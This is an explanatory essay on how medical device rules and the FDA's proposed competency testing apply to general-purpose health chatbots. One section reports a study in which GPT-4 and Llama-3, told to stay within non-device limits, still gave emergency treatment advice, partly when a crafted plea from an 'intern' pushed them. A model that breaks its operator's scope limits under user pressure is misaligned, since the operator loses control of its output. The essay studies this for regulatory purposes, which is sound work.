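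Having clinicians answer first has limited benefit. Everett and colleagues found no advantage in overall accuracy, perhaps because clinicians who defer less also miss some good advice. In the arithmetic above, this design raises c but may also raise f. The physicians who used CORA also answered first, and they still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong.

Warnings may help too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students played clinicians classifying tissue samples, and a warning reduced how much of the AI's bias they absorbed. It is unclear whether the effect would last in doctors who see the same warning every day.

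The best evidence that human review can work comes from dictated notes. *For the record* reports that it reduced the rate of clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The task suits human review because a reviewer who was present can compare the text with what was said. According to the paper, omissions are harder to spot than wrong words.

Evidence from ordinary practice also offers some reassurance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial of a chatbot that prepares patients for specialist appointments. Researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments, and found that a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial did not test how doctors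 would respond to a wrong assessment.

### How much of a lower tier review earns

The 2014 categories rank risks consistently if each step multiplies expected harm by ten. On that assumption, a reviewer has to prevent 90% of the harm from errors to justify a category one step lower. The table compares this threshold with the results above, without counting any errors that the reviewer adds.

| Output and reviewer | Wrong outputs corrected or rejected | Errors divided by |
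|---|---|---|
| Dictated notes, human editors | 88% | 8 |
| Electrocardiogram readings, clinicians | 75% | 4 |
| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists | 46% | 1.8 |
| Skin questions, physicians using CORA | 34% | 1.5 |
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 1.2 |

A full step down is therefore reasonable when a qualified person has time to check the output against something independent, such as a recording of what was said. Doctors who review plausible diagnoses remove perhaps a third to a half of the errors, which is a useful reduction but much smaller than a full step. These studies may underestimate doctors, because a doctor is probably more likely to notice an absurd output, such as a tenfold overdose, than a subtly wrong diagnosis, and absurd outputs can do the most harm. A maker who wants the lower tier could be asked to measure c and f with the intended reviewers, using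 outputs that include realistic errors.

The evidence does not support treating an output as less risky because a lay user reviews it. The IMDRF's rule for unsupported lay users is consistent with this but applies only to serious situations, and the FDA is considering a similar adjustment for patients. A patient's freedom to ignore a chatbot matters for consent, but it does little to protect them from a wrong answer they cannot recognise.

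## Intended use, and models whose uses are not fixed

A regulator can treat human review as lowering risk only if it knows what the software is for. Under the 2014 matrix, the regulator learns this from the manufacturer's definition statement. The maker of a general-purpose model can write this statement in two ways, and neither leads to a useful category.

The maker can state no medical purpose. The model is then not a medical device and has no category, however many people ask it about their health. Or the maker can say that the model answers any medical question. Some of those questions concern strokes and heart attacks, and a product takes the highest category of any of its stated uses, so the model goes into category IV. If U is the set of medical uses that the maker states, then

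category of the product = highest category of any use in U

If U is empty, there is no highest category to find. If U contains every medical use, the answer is always IV.

The matrix therefore cannot rank general-purpose models against each other. Suppose two companies say their chatbots can answer every kind of medical question, which puts both chatbots in category IV. One is mainly a homework helper, and one conversation in 1,000 is about chest pain. People use the other mostly for questions about their health, and one conversation in ten is about chest pain. Under the invented figures used earlier, a wrong output that drives a decision in a critical situation has an expected harm of 300 units. If both chatbots were always wrong about chest pain, this would add an average of 0.3 units of harm per conversation for the homework helper and 30 for the other.

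The highest-category rule prevents a maker from getting a lower category for a product with a dangerous use by adding harmless ones. But it works only if the uses are few enough to list.

### Three questions in one conversation

Suppose a woman asks a consumer chatbot three questions within ten minutes: whether she should see a doctor tonight about tightness in her chest, which cream to use on an itchy rash, and whether she can take a second dose of the antibiotic she started that afternoon. The table applies the 2014 definitions as if a separate product answered each question.

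| Question | Role of the answer | Situation | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does my chest need a doctor tonight? | Drives | Critical | III |
| Which cream should I use? | Informs or drives | Non-serious | I |
| Can I take a second dose? | Drives | Serious, raised to critical for a lay user | III |

If she then asks directly whether she is having a heart attack, an answer would diagnose a critical condition, which is category IV. The conversation has covered the whole range from I to IV, and her wording, not the maker's statement, determined the category at each point.

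Separate categories also don't account for how the answers depend on each other. A rash and a tight chest soon after taking a new drug can be signs of a severe allergic reaction, which can kill within minutes. A category I program for rashes might recommend a cream, which would be very bad advice in this case, though good for most rashes. Only software that has all three facts can recognize the possible reaction, which is an argument for general-purpose models in medicine.

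The FDA acknowledged part of this problem in its 2024 summary for its advisers. It wrote that when it is uncertain what a generative product might output, the bounds of the product's intended use can be hard to confirm, which makes its risk class hard to determine. In one of its examples, software meant to summarise a patient's visit invents a diagnosis that nobody raised. In another, an app meant to report known interactions between a herb and a drug also recommends a different combination. In both cases, the maker stated a narrow and fairly harmless use, but the output went beyond it.

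### Evidence of intent

Under US law, a maker may have a medical purpose for its product even if it states none. *Meaning of intended uses*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), lets the FDA consider the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution as well as the maker's statements. Those circumstances include whether the maker knows that people use the product for a purpose for which it is neither labeled nor advertised.

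Under the rule, the maker of a device that is authorised by the FDA, or exempt from authorisation, is not considered to intend a new use solely because it knows that health care providers use the device that way. This protects companies whose customers practise ordinary off-label medicine. A consumer chatbot falls outside the wording of this protection because it has no authorisation and most of its users are not health care providers. This does not prove that its maker intends a medical use, but it allows the maker's knowledge to count as evidence of that intent.

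Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) lists other kinds of evidence, including internal company documents, directions to sales staff, consumers' intent, and a product's "well-known uses and abuses". Companies had asked the FDA to consider only their promotional claims. According to RAPS's *FDA finalizes long awaited intended use rule*, the agency refused, saying the statute did not require such a narrow scope.

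ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, is the most prominent product to test this on. OpenAI says it can use health records that people upload to help them understand test results and prepare for appointments, but that it "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, argues that this disclaimer should not settle the matter. People will predictably ask about a lingering cough to avoid the cost of a doctor, and OpenAI acknowledges that users of its original chatbot routinely ask about health. Martin and Peile treat the lack of safeguards against such use as a design choice, and therefore as evidence of intent.

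That last step goes too far, because search engines and medical encyclopaedias don't stop readers from diagnosing their own coughs either, and few people would call them medical devices. The invitation to upload records is much better evidence that the product is a medical device, because the records let it comment on a particular patient. In its 2024 summary, the FDA says that software giving patients their own diagnosis or treatment recommendations is a focus of its oversight. Whether ChatGPT Health does this depends on its answers. Telling a user to stop a blood pressure tablet because of a potassium level would be a treatment recommendation, but explaining what the level measures would not.

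Ordinary chatbots have no comparable feature or health branding, so the case against them depends more on how people use them. According to MedTech Dive, William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told FDA advisers in 2025 that nearly a quarter of language model users in one survey had used a model for mental health. The figure covers only language model users and does not include use for physical illness. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, notes that the public increasingly relies on these models for health decisions, although the models come with statements that they should not be used for clinical decisions.

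Agnew also said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. The American rule counts statements by a maker's representatives as evidence of intent, but it is unclear whether a chatbot's own output could qualify.

A broad reading of intent can bring a chatbot into the classification system as a medical device even if its maker denies that it is one, but this does not solve the problem of classifying it. If there is evidence that people ask the chatbot about everything, then its intended uses include everything, and the matrix puts it in category IV, the highest.

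### Telling a model not to act like a device

A maker might try to keep its model outside device law by instructing it to give only general information. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested this approach on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*. The figures here come from the preprint; *npj Digital Medicine* published the final version in March 2025.

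The researchers told each model that it was a decision support tool without FDA authorisation. They also told it that it could support a health professional's judgement but not replace or direct it, and that giving a specific diagnosis or treatment, especially in an emergency, would break this rule. They then made three requests in turn. The first was about preventive care, the second was about an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, stroke or an opioid overdose), and the third was a plea from a supposed intern who did not know what to do. They repeated this five times in each of five clinical settings, so each model gave 25 answers to each kind of request.

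| Request | GPT-4 answers that broke the rule | Llama-3 answers that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from the intern | 80% | 36% |

The researchers designed the plea to break the model's restrictions, but a plain question about an emergency broke them more often. The zero for Llama-3 does not count four answers about preventive care in which the model displayed the forbidden kind of advice before a refusal quickly replaced it. This kind of filter gives users time to read the advice it is supposed to block.

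Weissman told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the models in the published study still produced such output when the researchers gave them one or more examples of acceptable answers.

Both models date from May 2024, and current models may follow this kind of instruction more reliably. The FDA has relaxed its policy on single recommendations since the study, but the emergency answers would probably still count as device output because they are time-critical.

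Perfect compliance would also probably not have been better for patients. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, and some, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose, were things any bystander should do. A model that followed the instruction would have withheld that advice. Their judgement is a little generous, though, because a table in the preprint lists aspirin as Llama-3's suggestion for stroke, the allergic reaction and the overdose. Aspirin treats neither of the last two, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

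The main lesson for regulators is that instructions to a model are good evidence of what its maker wants but don't reliably predict what the software will do. The matrix is based only on what the maker wants.

### Regulating the function instead of the model

The best reply to the dilemma is that nobody needs to classify a general-purpose model. Innolitics quotes the FDA's 2026 discussion paper as saying that the agency "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". The agency would evaluate the finished product, as configured for its users, and not the foundation model alone. A company that builds a product for one medical purpose becomes responsible for that product, even if another company made the model. Similarly, under the regulation on intended use, a seller who intends a product for different uses than its supplier did must provide labelling for the new uses.

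UpDoc is the clearest example so far. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. The clearance letter and summary from the FDA (2025) describe how it works:

1. A health professional chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rules for adjusting the dose.
2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, doses and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking.
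3. The software applies the professional's rules to these data and tells the patient the next dose.
4. If the patient reports a symptom that the rules do not cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* names two separate parts of the device, a conversation service and a clinical service. The FDA also approved in advance certain changes that the company can make without a new submission, as long as the dose calculation remains deterministic (the same data always give the same dose).

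Neither document mentions a language model. The evidence that the product uses one comes from UpDoc and its patent. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that in June 2026 the company described its product as the first cleared medical software to use language models that talk to patients. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* cites the patent, in which a language model conducts the conversation while a clinical algorithm determines the dose.

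In September, however, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Both accounts can be correct, because the FDA's 2024 summary counted only devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality. If UpDoc's language model only turns speech into data for a conventional dose calculator, the agency can reasonably leave the product out, while a company that wants to be first has as good a reason to include it.

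UpDoc drives decisions about a serious condition, which puts it in category II, or III if its users count as unsupported. The FDA put it in class II by comparing it with d-Nav, an older insulin calculator that uses a keypad instead of conversation. The company submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests but no clinical tests. A general-purpose chatbot that also discusses insulin could not have used this comparison, because its intended use would have been different.

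The conversation still carries some risk under the fixed protocol. If the language model recorded a glucose reading of 250 when the patient had said 150, the calculator would base the dose on the wrong reading. By default, the software limits each adjustment to 20%, so a patient on 20 units would receive at most 4 units too many from one such error. Repeated errors in the same direction could add up until the dose reached the professional's maximum. The FDA's published documents give no error rate for the conversation service.

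### What narrowing costs

UpDoc can be graded because it leaves out most of what a language model can do. It does not interpret symptoms and is not for people with type 1 diabetes. If the woman with the rash used it and reported a tight chest that her protocol did not cover, it would lock and tell her to seek medical attention. That is safe, but it would do the same for an unlisted symptom of no importance. Separate narrow products for chest pain, rashes and antibiotics would be even worse for her, because she would have to know which to open and none of them would have all three facts.

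The company building the product also becomes responsible for a model it may be unable to inspect. The FDA's discussion paper suggests a voluntary file, in which the model's developer would give the agency confidential information that device makers could refer to. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compares this to the way a maker of drug capsules can disclose their ingredients to the FDA without telling the drug company. The agency asks what would make such a file useful when model developers have little incentive to disclose anything.

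A related difficulty arises in European law, which requires manufacturers to identify, estimate and control their product's risks. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that a language model's general capabilities conflict with this requirement even after a company has adapted the model to one medical task, because those capabilities remain in the product.

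Whether a model stays within a narrow scope depends mostly on how its maker enforces that scope. An instruction in the prompt is the weakest method, as Weissman and colleagues found, and it has more chances to fail as a conversation gets longer. If a model left its scope in one reply out of 200, and replies were independent, it would do so at least once in about 2% of four-reply conversations and about 18% of 40-reply conversations. The true figure for long conversations could well be higher, because the model's earlier replies affect its later ones and some users will deliberately try to get it to leave its scope.

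In UpDoc's design, by contrast, the language model does not choose the dose, so a patient cannot change the dosing rules by arguing with the conversation service. The patient could still enter false readings, or perhaps persuade the conversation service to say something that the clinical service never produced. A stricter design would show the patient only the clinical service's instructions, word for word, but the conversation would be less natural. Innolitics advises makers to constrain both inputs and outputs so that a user cannot use a cleared device as a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT, and the FDA's discussion paper would include staying within scope among the skills to test.

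So function-level regulation resolves the dilemma for companies willing to build narrow products, but not for makers of consumer chatbots, who do not want to narrow them.

### Whether general chatbots belong in device law

One argument for including general-purpose models in medical device regulation is that the present rules reward companies for claiming less about what their products do. UpDoc named a medical purpose, restricted its product to that purpose and had to seek clearance. A chatbot that carries a disclaimer but will discuss insulin with anyone does not face the same review. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that nobody wants to be the guinea pig. If the FDA never acts against products with broad uses and modest claims, companies have little reason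 to build narrow ones and test them.

The Petrie-Flom Center's article adds that people who can't easily afford a doctor are the most likely to be misled, since they have a strong reason to believe that nothing is wrong. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, calls commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants greater oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. That proposal would go beyond reinterpreting intended use, because oversight would no longer depend on which uses the maker promotes.

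There is also a practical argument for FDA regulation, which is that states may set their own rules if the FDA does not. Martin and Peile count more than 200 chatbot laws across 48 states, mostly about transparency, consumer protection and child safety. Sharif Vakili, UpDoc's chief executive, told MedTech Dive that without leadership from the FDA, companies face a patchwork of rules. He has an interest in FDA regulation, because UpDoc already has a clearance that its competitors would need if the FDA required one, but any developer selling one chatbot in every state would have the same complaint.

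On the opposing side, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) insists that "device" should not include tools outside the statutory definition, and warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful products. The FDA has not claimed that such tools are devices. Covington points out that the discussion paper accepts that "some or all" of the generative functions now used in health care may not be ones the agency focuses on.

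A more serious objection is that the FDA has no suitable tier for a general chatbot. It would start in class III as a new type of device, and its maker could get a lower class only by showing that controls are enough for uses that nobody can list. Developers also update their models often, and a significant change to a device can require a new submission. The easiest response would be to make the chatbot refuse medical questions. Patients would no longer get its bad advice about chest pain, but they would also lose its instructions for giving naloxone to someone who has stopped breathing. Whether they would be safer depends on what they would do instead, and many would use a search engine or get no advice at all.

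This objection is persuasive against requiring premarket review for every chatbot, but much less so for products that a company promotes for health and connects to medical records. In those cases, the evidence of intent goes well beyond the company's knowledge of how people use the product, and the company has chosen to enter the medical market. The FDA could treat such a product as a device and still choose how strictly to enforce the requirements, as it already does for some symptom checkers.

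According to MedTech Dive, the FDA is also running a pilot, TEMPO, that exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The pilot could show how such products perform before the agency has to classify them, although patients bear the risk in the meantime.

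Weissman and colleagues suggest a more radical solution, a route to authorisation for "generalized" decision support that would not depend on a list of medical purposes. Weissman told Penn LDI that this would probably be easier than confining a language model to one purpose. He added that nobody yet knows how to ensure safety and effectiveness across such a broad range of uses.

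## Testing competence instead of listing uses

Medical boards in the United States already license doctors without listing the diseases they may treat. Candidates finish medical school, pass exams that sample a small part of medicine, and treat patients under supervision before they practise alone. The licence then lets them treat cases that no examiner anticipated.

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper considers a similar approach for generative AI, called competency assessment, which tests a system on a sample of skills and safety behaviours instead of on every use. Makers of conventional software usually test it on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. The FDA is considering a different method for generative devices because their range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for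 regulating GenAI devices*).

### Proposals to license AI like a clinician

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) had already gone further than the FDA in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, which asked whether it was time to license AI itself. They pointed to the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill before Congress that would let AI systems prescribe drugs without a person's approval. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial in the same journal, explains that such tools would hold licences as advanced practitioners, a group that includes nurse practitioners. The licence could replace FDA clearance or add to it.

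Two more proposals followed in 2026. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, reports that Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard want oversight to resemble the training of clinicians, with continuous learning, regular assessments and supervised practice. Alon Bergman, Bob Wachter and Zeke Emanuel focus on agents that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. Hodges (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, reports their premise that a shortage of clinicians creates urgent demand for such agents. According to Penn LDI, they consider licensing especially important for systems that set their own goals and carry out plans unsupervised.

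The FDA's paper cites both these proposals and a 2025 article by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, according to Innolitics. The agency's version includes the exams, something like supervised practice and later re-examination, but not the licence. A device would still need authorisation for an intended use.

### Ten elements to benchmark

The FDA calls the exam stage "benchmarking." It takes place outside the clinic and uses test sets that can be reused for later versions or other products. Makers would run these tests on the finished product. Innolitics lists the FDA's ten proposed elements in four groups.

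| Group | Element | What a test might look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | How soon the device reacts as a conversation becomes alarming, and whether it sends too many or too few people for care |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Whether manipulative users can draw it outside its purpose, and whether it refuses questions it should answer |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
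| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, and settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Working with numbers | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Whether users understand the answer, and whether its wording encourages over-reliance |
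| Generalizability | Robustness | Whether the answer survives repetition, rewording and long conversations |
| Generalizability | Subgroup performance | Results across dialects, accents, literacy levels and demographic groups |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and using tools | Noticing a tool's errors, and stopping for a person's approval before irreversible actions |

The earlier conversation about a tight chest, a rash and an antibiotic would be a good test of information gathering, because a device passes only if it connects the three facts. A set of separate questions could not detect a failure to connect them.

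The FDA would select the elements that apply to each device by its intended use and risk, so a chatbot without tools could skip the one on agentic conduct. The device maker would set its methods and pass marks in advance. The people scoring the answers, and any language model used as a judge, would have to be independent of both the maker and the model's developer.

The FDA names three weaknesses of public test sets. A model may have seen the questions during training (contamination), the best models may all score near the maximum (saturation), and the questions may not resemble what patients ask. Arnold & Porter notes that the agency is considering letting qualified third parties maintain test sets and run parts of the assessment. A private exam with fresh questions would reduce contamination and saturation, but someone would still have to collect realistic cases.

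### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

Benchmarking does not show how a device performs among real patients and staff, so the FDA adds a second stage, clinical confirmation. It describes five approaches, in rising order of rigour and of exposure for patients:

1. Retrospective evaluation runs the device on stored inputs from real patients, with synthetic data where real data are scarce.
2. Shadow deployment runs it on live cases but hides its outputs from the people providing care.
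3. Standardised patient interactions use trained actors, as medical schools do.
4. Clinician adjudication has clinicians judge the device's handling of real cases, with or without blinding.
5. A prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial, follows patients as they use the device or receive care that involves it.

The amount of testing a maker has to do would depend on the function's position on the 2026 grid, which combines the function's independence with the harm from a wrong output. A tool that suggests a cream for poison ivy might need testing only on stored cases, while one that starts clot-dissolving treatment on its own would be an obvious candidate for a prospective study. These are guesses, because the agency has not set particular requirements for different regions of the grid.

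The pass mark is also undecided. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two standards the FDA mentions for many devices: the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or "a median clinician in practice". The panel is probably the harder standard, since its members can correct each other. A device as good as the median clinician would still help a patient who would otherwise see a worse doctor or none.

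But a device that makes errors as often as doctors do can still pose a greater risk. Doctors have different blind spots, so a second opinion often catches the first doctor's mistake. Every copy of a device has the same blind spots, and they affect all of its users at once.

### Whether a model's skills go together

An exam can be short if passing it predicts skills it doesn't test. For doctors, this inference is usually safe. Someone who can work out a drug dose for a child with kidney disease can almost certainly convert pounds to kilograms. Examiners also don't test abilities that every candidate has, such as remembering what a patient said two minutes ago.

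It is much less clear that models work this way. *Should FDA Require Clinical Licensure* (2026) quotes an expert named McCoy on models' "fragile frontier", meaning that a model can excel at one test and fail badly at another. Stronger models tend to score higher on most tests, so a good result is some evidence of untested skills. But that pattern holds on average, and a regulator worries about the one skill in which an otherwise excellent model is dangerous.

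How much an exam reveals about untested skills depends on whether gaps in competence tend to occur together. Suppose a medical chatbot needs 100 skills, each with a 2% chance of a serious hidden gap, and an exam covers ten of them. If the gaps are independent, a perfect score on those ten leaves an 84% chance of at least one gap among the other 90. If a model has gaps either everywhere or nowhere, a perfect score rules them all out. Doctors are probably closer to the second case. Regulators could find out which case models are closer to by testing many of them on all ten elements and checking how well some scores predict the others.

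Examiners can ask a model far more questions than they can ask a doctor, who can sit an exam for only a day or two. A model can answer 100,000 questions overnight and do it again after every update, so examiners can rely less on inference from a small sample, provided that someone can write and mark that many good questions.

### Test scores and results with patients

In the Oxford-led trial of 2026, models did far better alone than members of the public did with the models' help. The trial is the clearest warning against relying on test scores, because a regulator who had seen only the models' own scores would have expected an excellent product. The FDA seems aware of the problem. According to Medical Device Network, it noted in 2025 that retrospective tests and static benchmarks help establish a baseline but are not designed to predict behaviour in dynamic settings.

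Standardised patients would expose part of this gap, because the device would have to ask for information instead of receiving a written case. They might not expose all of it, because an actor who knows that skipped insulin is the key fact will probably mention it when asked, while a real patient may not understand the question or be embarrassed by the answer.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In the 2026 comparison of question formats, models did worse on exam-style questions than on natural messages, so an examiner who used only the exam format would have underestimated them.

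Test scores seem to predict results better when the software receives the same input in the test and in practice. In the reanalysis of chest X-rays and possible melanomas, clinicians using a model did only slightly worse than the model alone. Unlike software that reads images, a chatbot for patients depends on how well they describe their problem. This suggests that such chatbots have a greater need for tests with real users, even when their benchmark scores are similar to those of image-reading software.

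One short instruction stopped three models from giving premature advice, which supports the FDA's decision to test the finished product. The foundation model's own score would have been misleading with or without the instruction. But a routine edit that deletes the instruction can bring the dangerous behavior back.

### How many tests a rare error takes

Digital Health Insights describes the regulator's problem as proving that enough outputs will be safe enough of the time. The amount of testing depends on how rare a dangerous answer has to be. If each independent trial produces one with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run supports 95% confidence that the rate is below p if a device with rate p would have such a run at most 5% of the time:

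(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that a system gives dangerous answers in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 test cases with no dangerous answers. If one dangerous answer occurs, the number rises to about 47,400. The IDx-DR trial enrolled 900 people, and a trial of that size with no dangerous answers would only show that the rate was below 1 in 300.

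Good devices will often fail such a test. A device that makes a dangerous error on average once in 20,000 trials is twice as safe as required, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without one. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need a true error rate of about 1 in 134,000.

The trials also have to be independent. A tester might write 300 cases and reword each one 100 times, which makes 30,000 conversations. If all versions of a case succeed or fail together, the test contains only 300 independent trials and establishes a limit of 1 in 100.

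Even if the trials are independent, the result applies only to the population they were drawn from. Suppose 1% of users write in a dialect that the model handles badly. A random sample of 30,000 conversations would include about 300 of theirs, so even if the test found no dangerous errors, the error rate for that group could still be as high as 1 in 100. If the sample came from one hospital, it wouldn't show how the model performs for patients elsewhere.

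Clinicians would also need 2,500 hours to read 30,000 answers at five minutes each, which explains the interest in using language models as judges. But if the judge misses half of the dangerous answers, a test in which it flags none establishes an upper limit of only 1 in 5,000 on the rate of dangerous answers. The result is worse if the judge and the device get the same facts wrong, because the judge then misses the errors the device tends to make.

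Testing can require far fewer trials if it focuses on the situations where dangerous errors can happen. Suppose they can happen only in emergencies, which make up 1% of conversations. The overall rate is then below 1 in 10,000 if the rate within emergencies is below 1 in 100, and showing this takes about 300 trials without a dangerous error instead of 30,000. But testers have to know which situations are dangerous, which is hardest for a product with open-ended uses. For example, recommending a rash cream may seem harmless, but it can be dangerous if the rash is an allergic reaction.

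The FDA has not settled how large the samples should be. Lenz expects sample sizes and statistical analysis to be the main challenge in clinical confirmation, as they are for other devices, and notes that the agency asks for advice on sample sizes and endpoints.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

A popular product quickly passes 30,000 conversations once it is on sale. The FDA is therefore considering "whether it is appropriate to accept greater premarket uncertainty" in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Crowell & Moring describe three possible parts of this monitoring. The maker would repeat the benchmarks at intervals against thresholds set in advance, clinicians would review a sample of real conversations, and the maker would watch for drift, a gradual loss of performance as users, data or the model change.

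Innolitics, which sells services to device makers, asked the FDA for this trade in 2024. It argues that a study before sale measures one version of a model in one population, months before launch. Monitoring covers the version that patients use and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Monitoring also costs a small company less before it has revenue.

That argument is right about what monitoring can measure, but it mostly leaves out the patients harmed while the evidence accumulates. Suppose a chatbot holds 1,000 conversations a day and gives a dangerous answer in one of them, and clinicians review ten at random each day. They would need 100 days, on average, to see the first dangerous answer, and by then about 100 people would have received one. Clinicians would find dangerous answers sooner if they reviewed conversations that mention alarming symptoms instead of a random sample.

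The trade makes most sense when errors become visible quickly and do little lasting damage. A tool that adjusts insulin in small steps gets a new glucose reading within hours, so its maker can spot a bad pattern early. A tool that tells people whether a lump needs examination may receive no feedback for years, because a person it wrongly reassured has no reason to complain. The second tool needs stronger evidence before sale, even if both have the same position on the grid.

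Past practice gives some reason to doubt that the FDA will go through with it. Lenz notes that earlier guidance allowed data collected after sale to fill gaps in the evidence of effectiveness, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data.

Industry is also divided about monitoring. The trade group AdvaMed, commenting on AI devices generally, opposed universal requirements and told the FDA that existing quality rules provide "robust mechanisms" for surveillance, according to MedTech Dive. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that oversight throughout a product's life raises costs and concentrates the market among well-funded vendors. Shared test sets would offset some of that cost, since each company would no longer have to build its own tests.

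### Changes after authorisation

Every result so far applies to one version of a device, but its maker can change the prompt, the sources it searches or the model itself. The FDA is considering controls for these changes, from a note in the maker's quality records to authorisation before the change takes effect.

A predetermined change control plan is a middle option. When the maker first applies for authorisation, it describes future changes and the tests they must pass. It can then make those changes without a new submission. Covington dates the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them and the FDA issued guidance. UpDoc's advance approval for certain changes works this way.

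For a generative device, the plan could specify the exam without specifying the next model, and the maker would switch to any version that passed. This is practical, but repeated attempts weaken the exam. A device whose dangerous error rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the 30,000-trial test by luck. If its maker tests ten versions of that quality on fresh samples, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. A plan should therefore require the maker to report failed attempts too.

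A device's behaviour can change without its maker doing anything, when the company that supplies its foundation model updates that model. Lenz points out that the current quality rules require new verification when the design changes, whereas a generative device can drift without any distinct modification. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as ways to detect and respond to updates. A maker can also insist on a fixed version of the model, but only for as long as the developer offers it.

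Innolitics has proposed rerunning a test every night to catch unannounced updates. This would quickly reveal a general decline in performance but could miss an increase in rare dangerous answers. If an update raised the rate of dangerous answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a test of 1,000 independent questions would still have a 37% chance of finding none on a given night.

The voluntary file on foundation models, which the FDA calls a master file, would help with some of this. In it, a developer would describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results for different subgroups and its safeguards. It would also cover audit logs and commitments to announce updates. Device makers would need the developer's permission to refer to the file, and the file would not authorise the model for any use.

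The commitment to announce updates may be the most useful part, because a device maker cannot retest after a change it does not know about. Information about training data could also show whether the model was trained on the exam questions. Developers have little incentive to disclose, but Innolitics suggests that they could use disclosure to attract device makers as customers. This is plausible where several models are about equally good, though a developer whose model is clearly the best has less reason to do it.

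### Legal authority, liability and the word "competency"

The extent of the FDA's legal authority is an open question. Lenz thinks that the proposals for testing before sale fit existing processes, since benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, but that the monitoring proposals may need new powers. After the FDA's 2024 advisory meeting, AdvaMed held that the agency's powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach*.

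Comparing AI with doctors raises a deeper legal problem, because states license doctors. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, asserts state control over the practice of medicine and would license clinical AI by role, from informational to autonomous, and by condition, from preventive to critical. These scales closely resemble the ones the FDA and the IMDRF already use, so licensing would not remove the need for risk tiers. With licensing, a company could need both FDA authorisation and a licence in every state.

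The FDA can reply that it would borrow only the method of the exam. A device that passes would not become a practitioner, and the agency would still judge whether a product is safe and effective for its purpose. This reply is convincing for supervised tools but less so for an agent that diagnoses and prescribes on its own.

Licensing also works partly because a doctor has something to lose. A board can suspend a doctor, and a patient can sue one, but neither threat can deter a model. The editorial on licensing lists defining who is responsible as one of the main difficulties. The model's developer, the device maker and the hospital may each control part of the product, and the FDA is asking how to divide monitoring duties among such parties. Provider groups want technology companies to be responsible. The simplest rule would hold the device maker responsible to patients and let it recover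 costs from the model's developer by contract. The maker of IDx-DR already accepts liability, but it controls a narrow product, and a company that rents its model would take on a much larger risk.

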